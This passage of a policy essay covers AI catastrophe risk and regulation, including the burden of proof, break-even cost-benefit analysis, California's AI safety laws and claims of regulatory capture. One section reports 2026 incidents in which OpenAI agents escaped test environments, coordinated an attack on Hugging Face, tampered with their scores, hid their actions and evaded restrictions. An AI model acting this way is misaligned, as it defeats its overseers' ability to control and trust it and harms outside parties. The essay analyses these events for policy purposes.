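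The critics are right that catastrophe is not most researchers' top priority. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals, though a person can worry about both.

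Worrying about an AI catastrophe does not seem to make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The experiments did not test whether the same holds for parliaments, which have limited time to divide among issues.

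This is an argument for regulating present harms instead, so it is of little use to a government that also opposes those rules.

### What the 2026 incidents show

In February 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was.

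Britain's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It tested models on the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers, and two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But the institute had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted, and it thought an attempt would probably fail in the real world. So at the end of 2025, the evidence that models could do harmful things was stronger than the evidence that they would do them on their own.

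The July incident changed that. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tests to complete separately, some of which were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The agents found ways to communicate, divided up the work and reached the internet. Some tried to interfere with their own scores or conceal what they were doing. OpenAI invited two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack, SMARTmania reports. Russell said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

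Narayanan and Kapoor mention later cases in which OpenAI agents used an old website to communicate despite restrictions, and others tried to plant malicious software in a public collection of code. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them. According to IBTimes UK, companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. There are probably other cases that remain unknown.

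Security specialists mostly blame the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that words like "rogue" could help OpenAI avoid responsibility while a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general investigate. Olson says nothing in the records shows that the agents felt or wanted anything in the human sense.

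These criticisms are fair, but they don't make the incident less worrying. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. The attack would have caused Hugging Face the same problem whether or not the agents wanted anything.

The incidents are strong evidence that agents can pursue aims their makers didn't intend, and that they can act on those aims together and in large numbers. They are also evidence that correction can be slow, since OpenAI took days to notice. But people did regain control, and the agents were seeking a better test result rather than lasting power. None of the incidents came close to the damage in the fourth step, and they can't be used to estimate the probability of extinction.

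These incidents should still change people's estimates somewhat. Suppose incidents like these are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one where companies will get their agents under control. The number three is invented, but the real ratio can't be very large, because careless companies with capable agents would produce such incidents in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 should now put it at about 3 in 1,000, and someone who put it at 10% should now put it at 25%. The two would still disagree widely, but the first would have less reason to call the fear a hoax.

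## How much evidence a government should need before it acts

Two governments that agree on all the evidence about AI can still make opposite decisions if they place the burden of proof on different parties. Suppose both accept that the yearly chance of catastrophe is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that nobody can narrow the range. The first government requires developers to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 before they release a model. They can't, so it blocks the release. The second requires its own regulator to show that the chance is above 1 in 1,000 before restricting anyone. The regulator can't, so the release goes ahead.

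They can also disagree about how strong the proof must be. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English judge, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Much weaker evidence justifies leaving a building when a fire alarm sounds, because leaving for nothing wastes ten minutes and staying in a real fire can be fatal. The evidence a government needs before it adopts a safety rule likewise depends on how much harm an unnecessary rule would do compared with the lack of a necessary one.

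### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is the idea that a government should sometimes act against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. People use the name for two quite different rules.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls the weak versions sensible. Weak precaution rules out the bad argument that a government must be certain before it acts,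 but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Most opponents of AI rules could accept it and then argue about what counts as "cost-effective".

The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the public to the people who propose a risky activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed to this in 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Critics often describe the strong form more harshly. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on a blog that favours light regulation, defines it as holding back innovations until their creators prove that they won't cause "any theoretical harms". No developer could prove that, and the Wingspread statement doesn't require it, though a demanding enough preclearance test would come close to requiring it.

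Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids everything, including precaution. Suppose a new model might help terrorists and might also help researchers cure a disease. Releasing it creates an unproven risk of serious harm. Blocking it creates another, because patients may die waiting for the cure. A government that must avoid all such risks can't do either. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice the harm a technology might do and forget the benefits they would give up, as Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains.

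This is a decisive objection to strong precaution as a general rule, but it doesn't show that a government should ignore unproven dangers. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2012) keeps a narrower version of the principle for catastrophic risks and irreversible harms, with margins of safety for some lesser risks. AI might well qualify under the first two.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcome

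In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. The possibility of an AI catastrophe is closer to uncertainty, which is why some people want a rule that doesn't require probabilities.

The best-known rule of this kind is maximin. A government using it chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the rule to AI and describes a widely held view that precaution may be justified when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.

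The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin in 1975. Someone in New York has a dull, badly paid job and receives a much better offer in Chicago, but has to fly there to accept it. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting is death, and under maximin the person should keep the bad job. Sunstein makes a related point in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application. He warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would be very costly, sacrifice large benefits or "miracles", or create uncertain risks of its own. A ban on frontier AI could meet all three conditions.

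The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits maximin to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the risky options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet these conditions, because the probability of a plane crash is known and the traveller cares about getting the better job. AI arguably meets the first two conditions but probably not the third, because most people would care a great deal about new medicines or much higher incomes.

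Maximin is also useless for choosing among most of the measures that governments are discussing. An audit makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without one, and maximin provides no reason to require it. Only a measure that made catastrophe impossible, such as a perfectly enforced worldwide ban, would improve the worst case. People who want incident reports or audits therefore need a different argument.

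### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they would do serious harm. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, existing laws and changes in people's habits. His main reason is that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good or bad for, so people have to find out by using it. He also argues that governments will block the greatest benefits of new technologies if they base policy on worst-case scenarios.

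This describes well how the early web developed, and the burden of proof it places on regulators is reasonable for most inventions. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and even then the company may be unable to compensate them for the damage. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful than the danger warrants.

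Thierer accepts some precaution when a harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An AI catastrophe could meet all four conditions once it began. But if "immediate" means the danger must already be present, the exception would apply too late to prevent a harm that develops quickly.

### The break-even probability

Cost-benefit analysis compares what a measure would cost with what it would prevent, weighting uncertain outcomes by their probability. A measure passes if its benefits are larger than its costs. American agencies have had to do this for major regulations since 1981. The inequality *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* from the first section is a simple cost-benefit test.

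The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating it is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check the estimates against. If a regulator makes up a probability, the dollar figure calculated from it is also made up, but its precision makes it look more reliable than it is.

Break-even analysis avoids some of this problem. Dividing both sides of the inequality by *r* × *L* gives

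*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

where *p*\* is the probability at which the measure exactly pays for itself. A government then has to judge only whether the real probability is higher or lower than *p*\*. Sunstein recommends the method in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) for cases where regulators can't put a number on a rule's benefits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure costs $2 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a $10 trillion loss. Ten percent of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, so the measure is worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2% a year ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion). If the measure also delays products and the country loses benefits worth $200 billion a year, the cost rises to $202 billion and the break-even probability rises to about 20% a year.

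A chance of 0.2% a year comes to about 2% over ten years, and a chance of 20% a year comes to about 90%. Someone can be very worried about AI without believing the chance is anywhere near 20% a year.

The table applies the same formula to four measures, again with a loss of $10 trillion. The third row adds the cost of a one-month delay ($55 billion over a decade, from the section on industry) to the $2 billion a year.

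| Measure (invented figures) | Cost per year | Risk removed | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | $50 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| Audits that delay nothing | $2 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| Preclearance that delays all of AI's benefits by a month | $7.5 billion | 10% | 0.75% |
| Preclearance that loses $200 billion of benefits a year | $202 billion | 10% | 20% |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% a year should support the safety plans and the audits but oppose both kinds of preclearance, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should support only the safety plans. The break-even probability in the last row is about 400 times the one in the first. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk in the previous section differed by a factor of only about eight, so the choice of measure can matter more than the disagreement about danger.

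The last row is also an extreme case. Under the economic projection in the section on industry, losing $200 billion a year for a decade would mean delaying all of AI's gains by about three and a half years. An opponent who relies on a cost of that size has to explain why approval would take so long. If preclearance removed half of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even probability would fall from 20% to 4%.

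The share of risk removed may be the weakest number in the calculation. Nobody has measured it for any frontier safety law, and it would be lower if AI development moved to other countries. If audits remove only 1% of the risk, their break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 2% a year. So opponents can weaken the case for audits more by showing that auditors miss the important problems than by objecting to their fees.

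### Very small chances of very large losses

The break-even probability falls as the loss gets larger. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean roughly 800 million deaths. If a regulator values each life at $1 million, much less than American agencies do, the loss is $800 trillion. The audits in the table then pay for themselves at a chance of 1 in 40,000 a year, and even the most expensive form of preclearance does at about 1 in 400. If the loss is human extinction and the regulator counts everyone who would otherwise have been born, almost any rule is worth its cost.

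Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows the problem with making decisions by simply multiplying probabilities by gains or losses. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. A regulator who used this method would be as easy to exploit. The same reasoning also works against safety rules. Someone could claim that a rule has a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying the invention that would have saved humanity from a plague. The regulator would then face an enormous possible loss on each side, with no way to compare them.

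One solution is to ignore risks below some minimum probability. American regulators, for example, often treat a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as negligible. But any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Another solution is to count only dangers for which someone can describe a route to disaster and give evidence for the steps. That seems better, because it excludes the mugger's threat without excluding a danger merely for being unlikely.

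Pascal's mugging is less relevant to AI than sceptics sometimes suggest. The superforecasters put the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The comparison is fair if the real chance is one in a billion, but anyone who makes it has to give some reason to think the chance is that small.

### When waiting is worth it

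Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that when people can't undo a decision and expect to learn more later, keeping their options open has a value of its own. Both sides of the AI debate can use this result. It gives governments a reason to restrict AI early, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, but also a reason to wait, because legislatures seldom repeal regulations and an industry that has moved abroad may not come back.

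Suppose a rule costs $5 billion a year. There is a 60% chance that the danger is real, in which case the rule prevents an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and a 40% chance that there is no danger at all. The government will find out which after one year. (These figures are invented too.)

If the government adopts the rule permanently, the average gain is $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over ten years. If it waits a year and then adopts the rule only if the danger is real, it has a 60% chance of gaining $5 billion a year for nine years, an average gain of $27 billion. If it adopts the rule now and repeals it after a year if the danger is not real, the average gain is $28 billion.

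In this example, waiting is much better than a permanent rule but slightly worse than a rule the government can repeal. That is a good argument for sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Waiting is valuable only if the government learns something during the year. Otherwise, the government loses a year of the rule's benefits, and its gain over the decade is $9 billion.

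The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has suggested that a government that doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is should intervene once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. That is sensible but hard to apply, because a government may recognise the moment only after it has passed. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become expensive.

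*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, gives the internet as an example. The internet's designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the connected machines. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. Governments dealt with that incident and later ones separately, and the insecure design remained in place as the internet became commercial.

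The report's other main cases are tobacco and fossil fuels, where the danger was also real and governments also acted late. Such cases make early action look wise. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is a counterexample. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning it because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the effect in rats didn't apply to humans, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. The warning had been unnecessary, but it did much less harm than a ban would have.

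### The argument over evidence-based policy

Nearly everyone in this debate wants AI policy to rest on evidence. But in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that waiting for proof can backfire, because the delay can keep a government from getting that evidence.

One of their reasons is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After its chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew. AI companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who would have to find the evidence against them.

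Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and oil companies called for more research to delay regulation, even when their own scientists had already found the danger. They print statements from those debates beside one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which. The exercise is clever but doesn't prove much, because people with good reasons for doubt use the same words as people with bad ones. The saccharin regulators, for example, would have done well to listen to someone who asked for more research.

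The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing information.

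They list 15 policies of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

They also explain why companies might not produce this information unless the law requires it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in emails and memos, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. When a company follows this advice, both it and the public know less about its product. A legal duty to document risks would require companies to keep these records, and a company that recorded a danger and ignored it would then risk a lawsuit.

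Casper and colleagues are less convincing about cost. They reasonably consider the burden of registering a model practically negligible. But their list also includes independent assessments, which could delay a release, and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety documents with another's, which would increase the risk of being sued. Process rules can be costly, so they still have to pass the break-even test.

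Another objection is that disclosure could lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. That is a strong reply to a company that wants to hide bad news, but a weaker one to someone who fears that lawmakers will misread a frightening test result, as they sometimes do.

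In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised the article in their paper. They thought its four goals for researchers and policymakers, such as a classification of AI risks, were so vague that existing work arguably met them already.

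The California report, which Bommasani helped write a few months later, is more specific. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They recommend rules that generate evidence: published information about safety practices, legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what older tools such as search engines already make possible.

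The two groups now recommend many of the same rules, and both think heavier restrictions need more evidence than disclosure does. A government can cite either paper to reject preclearance on the grounds that the danger is unproven, but neither paper supports rejecting incident reporting for that reason, because incident reports would help provide the missing evidence.

A legislature can also decide in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. For example, it could leave audits voluntary until a model passes a particular test of its ability to help make biological weapons, then require them. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the response. The test is the weak point, because someone has to design it and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

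### What California decided in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom has had to decide on three AI safety bills in three years. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. They would have had to be able to switch off their models, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The bill combined process rules with some substantive ones.

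Casper and colleagues are only partly right to list Newsom among those who opposed the bill because nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. In his veto letter, Newsom (2024) clearly endorsed weak precaution. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he called for safety protocols with severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

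His objections were mostly to the design of the bill. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He worried that it would restrict innovation and fail to keep up with the technology. He wanted any solution to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

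Some of these objections conflict. If small models are also dangerous, the natural remedy is to cover more of them, which would burden more companies and do more harm to innovation. The objection to size thresholds also can't have been decisive, because the law Newsom signed a year later has one too. The request for a trajectory analysis is more reasonable, because it requires evidence about the future rather than proof of past harm, and a government can get such evidence within months.

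The California report, which Newsom had requested, found that the evidence had grown since his veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from the companies' voluntary reports, so it depended on developers' willingness to publish bad news about their own products.

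Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), he called the report a "roadmap" for balancing innovation with public safety. He also stressed that there was no federal framework, and said California should align its law with federal standards if Congress adopted equally strong ones.

SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. Besides requiring the safety frameworks and incident reports described earlier, it protects whistleblowers and requires a state department to recommend updates to the law every year, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025). The yearly review lets the state regularly use what it learns. Three leaders of the expert group said the law moved California towards the "trust but verify" approach from their report. However, the law relies more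 on trust than on verification, because legislators had removed the independent audits. KQED covered the compromise under the less flattering headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Both the evidence and the bill changed between Newsom's veto and his signature, so it is hard to know which mattered more to him. The change in the bill was probably enough on its own to persuade him to sign. He had accepted in 2024 that the danger was real, and a disclosure law is worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a law with shutdown requirements and new liability.

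SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, addresses the lack of verification. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that it put one of the expert group's main recommendations into law (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). A state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

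*SB 813*, as published by GovBuddy, does not require developers to get an audit before they develop or deploy an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, having had an audit is relevant but not conclusive, so developers have some reason to get one. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria. An earlier version would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

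SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, so it places no binding safety measure on developers as this report defines the term. Newsom signed it two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the evidence of danger was much stronger than in 2025. The scheme is a modest response to the scale and potential consequences of AI, which he said "demand sustained action from every level of government" (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026).

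The law may still be a useful first step, because a state can't sensibly require audits until competent auditors exist. But as a source of evidence, it has the weakness that Casper and colleagues describe, since careful companies are the most likely to volunteer. The auditors must report to the legislature every year on their standards, methods and funding, but they don't have to include what they found in any company's models.

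## The claim that calls for regulation serve the companies that make them

Some opponents of safety laws argue that large AI companies promote fear of their own products because they would profit from the resulting rules. This argument implies both that people with something to gain have exaggerated the danger and that the rules would hurt smaller domestic firms that could otherwise challenge the leaders. Vice President Vance touched on it in Paris when he said governments should ask who benefits if an incumbent asks for safety rules.

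The claim that companies exaggerate the danger needs separate evidence from the claim that they propose laws to hurt their rivals. A company might exaggerate a danger and then propose a law that leaves small firms alone, or it might propose a law designed to cripple its rivals after describing the danger accurately.

### Sacks, Ferguson and Trump

David Sacks made this argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a post printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and should stop asking for an antitrust exemption and a government approval process.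 If they didn't slow down on their own, he added, that would show this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

Sacks has not always claimed that the danger is invented. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic, quotes him from May 2025 as calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". He complained then that Anthropic had exaggerated them beyond the evidence. An objection he made in August 2026 applies only to preclearance. He said that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues. He expected the queue to slow American companies and end in "pure regulatory capture".

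Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. He said on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. He called this his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Baker Botts reports that he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to gain an anti-competitive "moat".

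Ferguson is right that the two requests are more worrying together than apart, because a rule that keeps newcomers out and permission for incumbents to coordinate would give companies most of what they need to form a cartel. Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, but OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, and several antitrust experts said that existing law already allows such conversations. If they are correct, Congress can refuse the waiver without much harm to safety, though whether developers should have safety duties would remain an open question.

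Sacks and Ferguson also describe the market differently. A month before his warning, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, the leading companies have a strong motive to keep out newcomers who could threaten them. Sacks says two companies are already pulling away from everyone else, and if he is right, they have less need of the government's help to do that.

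Garekar reports that Trump asked on social media when anyone had ever seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant it as a reason to distrust them, but it conflicts with the capture argument. Sacks thinks the rules would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Trump thinks the same kind of rules, strongly applied, would ruin them. Few people would bankrupt themselves to support a hoax, so if Trump is right about the effect, the most natural explanation for the request is that the executives believe the danger is real.

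The two are compatible if the executives are calling for regulation cynically, expecting mild rules that they can influence, but fail to see that a later government could apply those rules harshly.

Business leaders have often asked for regulation, but seldom for rules that would ruin their companies. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its smaller rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because they expected its limits on advertising to freeze every company's market share.

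### How an industry acquires regulation

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture. He argued that, as a rule, industries obtain their own regulation, and governments design and run it mainly to benefit them. A government can give firms things they can't get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and limits on new competitors. In return, firms can give politicians votes and money.

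The public usually loses this contest because its losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule is worth $200 million a year to one company and costs 100 million customers $2 each. The company can afford to hire lobbyists, but no customer will lobby over $2. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be lower where trucks competed more directly with railways, and higher where many farmers owned trucks.

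Stigler's theory doesn't make capture inevitable. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of most established firms, which had benefited from the old rules for decades.

The economist Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that a regulation can have two groups of supporters with different motives. When some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were closed. Politicians could justify the law with the Baptists' moral reasons and also benefit from the bootleggers' money. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), comparing worried researchers to the Baptists and the heads of AI companies to the bootleggers.

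American toy safety law shows that a rule addressing a real danger can still favour the company that caused the scandal. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. Congress then required independent laboratories to test children's products, but it let regulators approve a manufacturer's own laboratory if the company shielded it from pressure. Regulators approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009. Small toymakers, most of whom had no part in the recalls, had to pay outside laboratories until Congress eased the burden on them in 2011.

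Daniel Carpenter and David Moss make two further distinctions in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule, and weak if special interests have made a rule worse but it still does more good than harm. Firms can capture a government by weakening its rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, as well as by turning the rules against competitors. So anyone who wants to reject a safety law because a company influenced it still has to show that the law is worse than having no law.

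### Self-interested warnings can be true

A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, dropped its opposition to international limits on them in 1986. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the ozone layer was still in danger.

A commercial motive makes a company's warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an AI company would issue warnings with a probability of 90% if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought the chance of serious danger was 10% should raise it to 50% after hearing the warning. If the company's commercial interests mean it would warn 60% of the time even without any danger, the same person should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If the company would warn equally often in either case,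 the estimate should stay at 10%. Self-interest can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence against the danger.

The better evidence comes from people who have nothing to gain. The surveys of researchers and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in don't depend on Amodei's honesty. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He and his colleagues could be wrong about the danger, but his account is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are only pretending to be afraid.

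### Four tests for a proposal

It is difficult to know an executive's motives, but four features of a bill help to distinguish an attempt at regulatory capture from a sincere proposal.

**Small firms.** A company that wants to hold back challengers needs a rule that applies to them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a cost it also pays, as long as its rivals suffer more. If compliance costs each company $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of sales for a company that sells $20 billion and 2.5% for one that sells $200 million. If the burden moves $50 million of sales from the small company to the large one, and a fifth of that is profit, the large company gains $10 million, or $5 million after its compliance costs. If the law exempts the small company, the large one loses $5 million.

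A sincere proposal should require the company that makes it to do something it might otherwise avoid. A rule that merely writes the company's current practices into law burdens only competitors that do less. Such a rule may still be useful, since companies can change their practices.

**Stricter law.** A company may support a weak rule in order to remove or prevent a strong one. Preemption is the usual method.

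**Auditors.** If a company chooses and pays the people who check it, they have a reason to please it.

No single test can settle whether a company's call for regulation is self-serving. A selfish company might accept an exemption for start-ups because its real rivals are large, and a sincere one might accept preemption of state laws because it can't get a federal law passed otherwise.

### Anthropic's draft bill

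Politico revealed in October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers' main duties would be to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents to the Commerce Department and undergo periodic reviews by independent evaluators. The department could seek to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent and foreseeable threat of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

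The bill's exemption for small firms looks generous. The framework behind it, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Almost no start-up would meet both conditions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had recommended aiming frontier laws at large companies in this way, partly because technical thresholds for models go out of date quickly. Dean Ball then joined Trump's science office, so the idea has supporters beyond Anthropic's allies.

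This makes it hard to argue that the bill is meant to crush small competitors, but some of them still object. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules for such an important technology. That is a fair complaint about who has influence, but it doesn't identify a burden the bill would place on his company.

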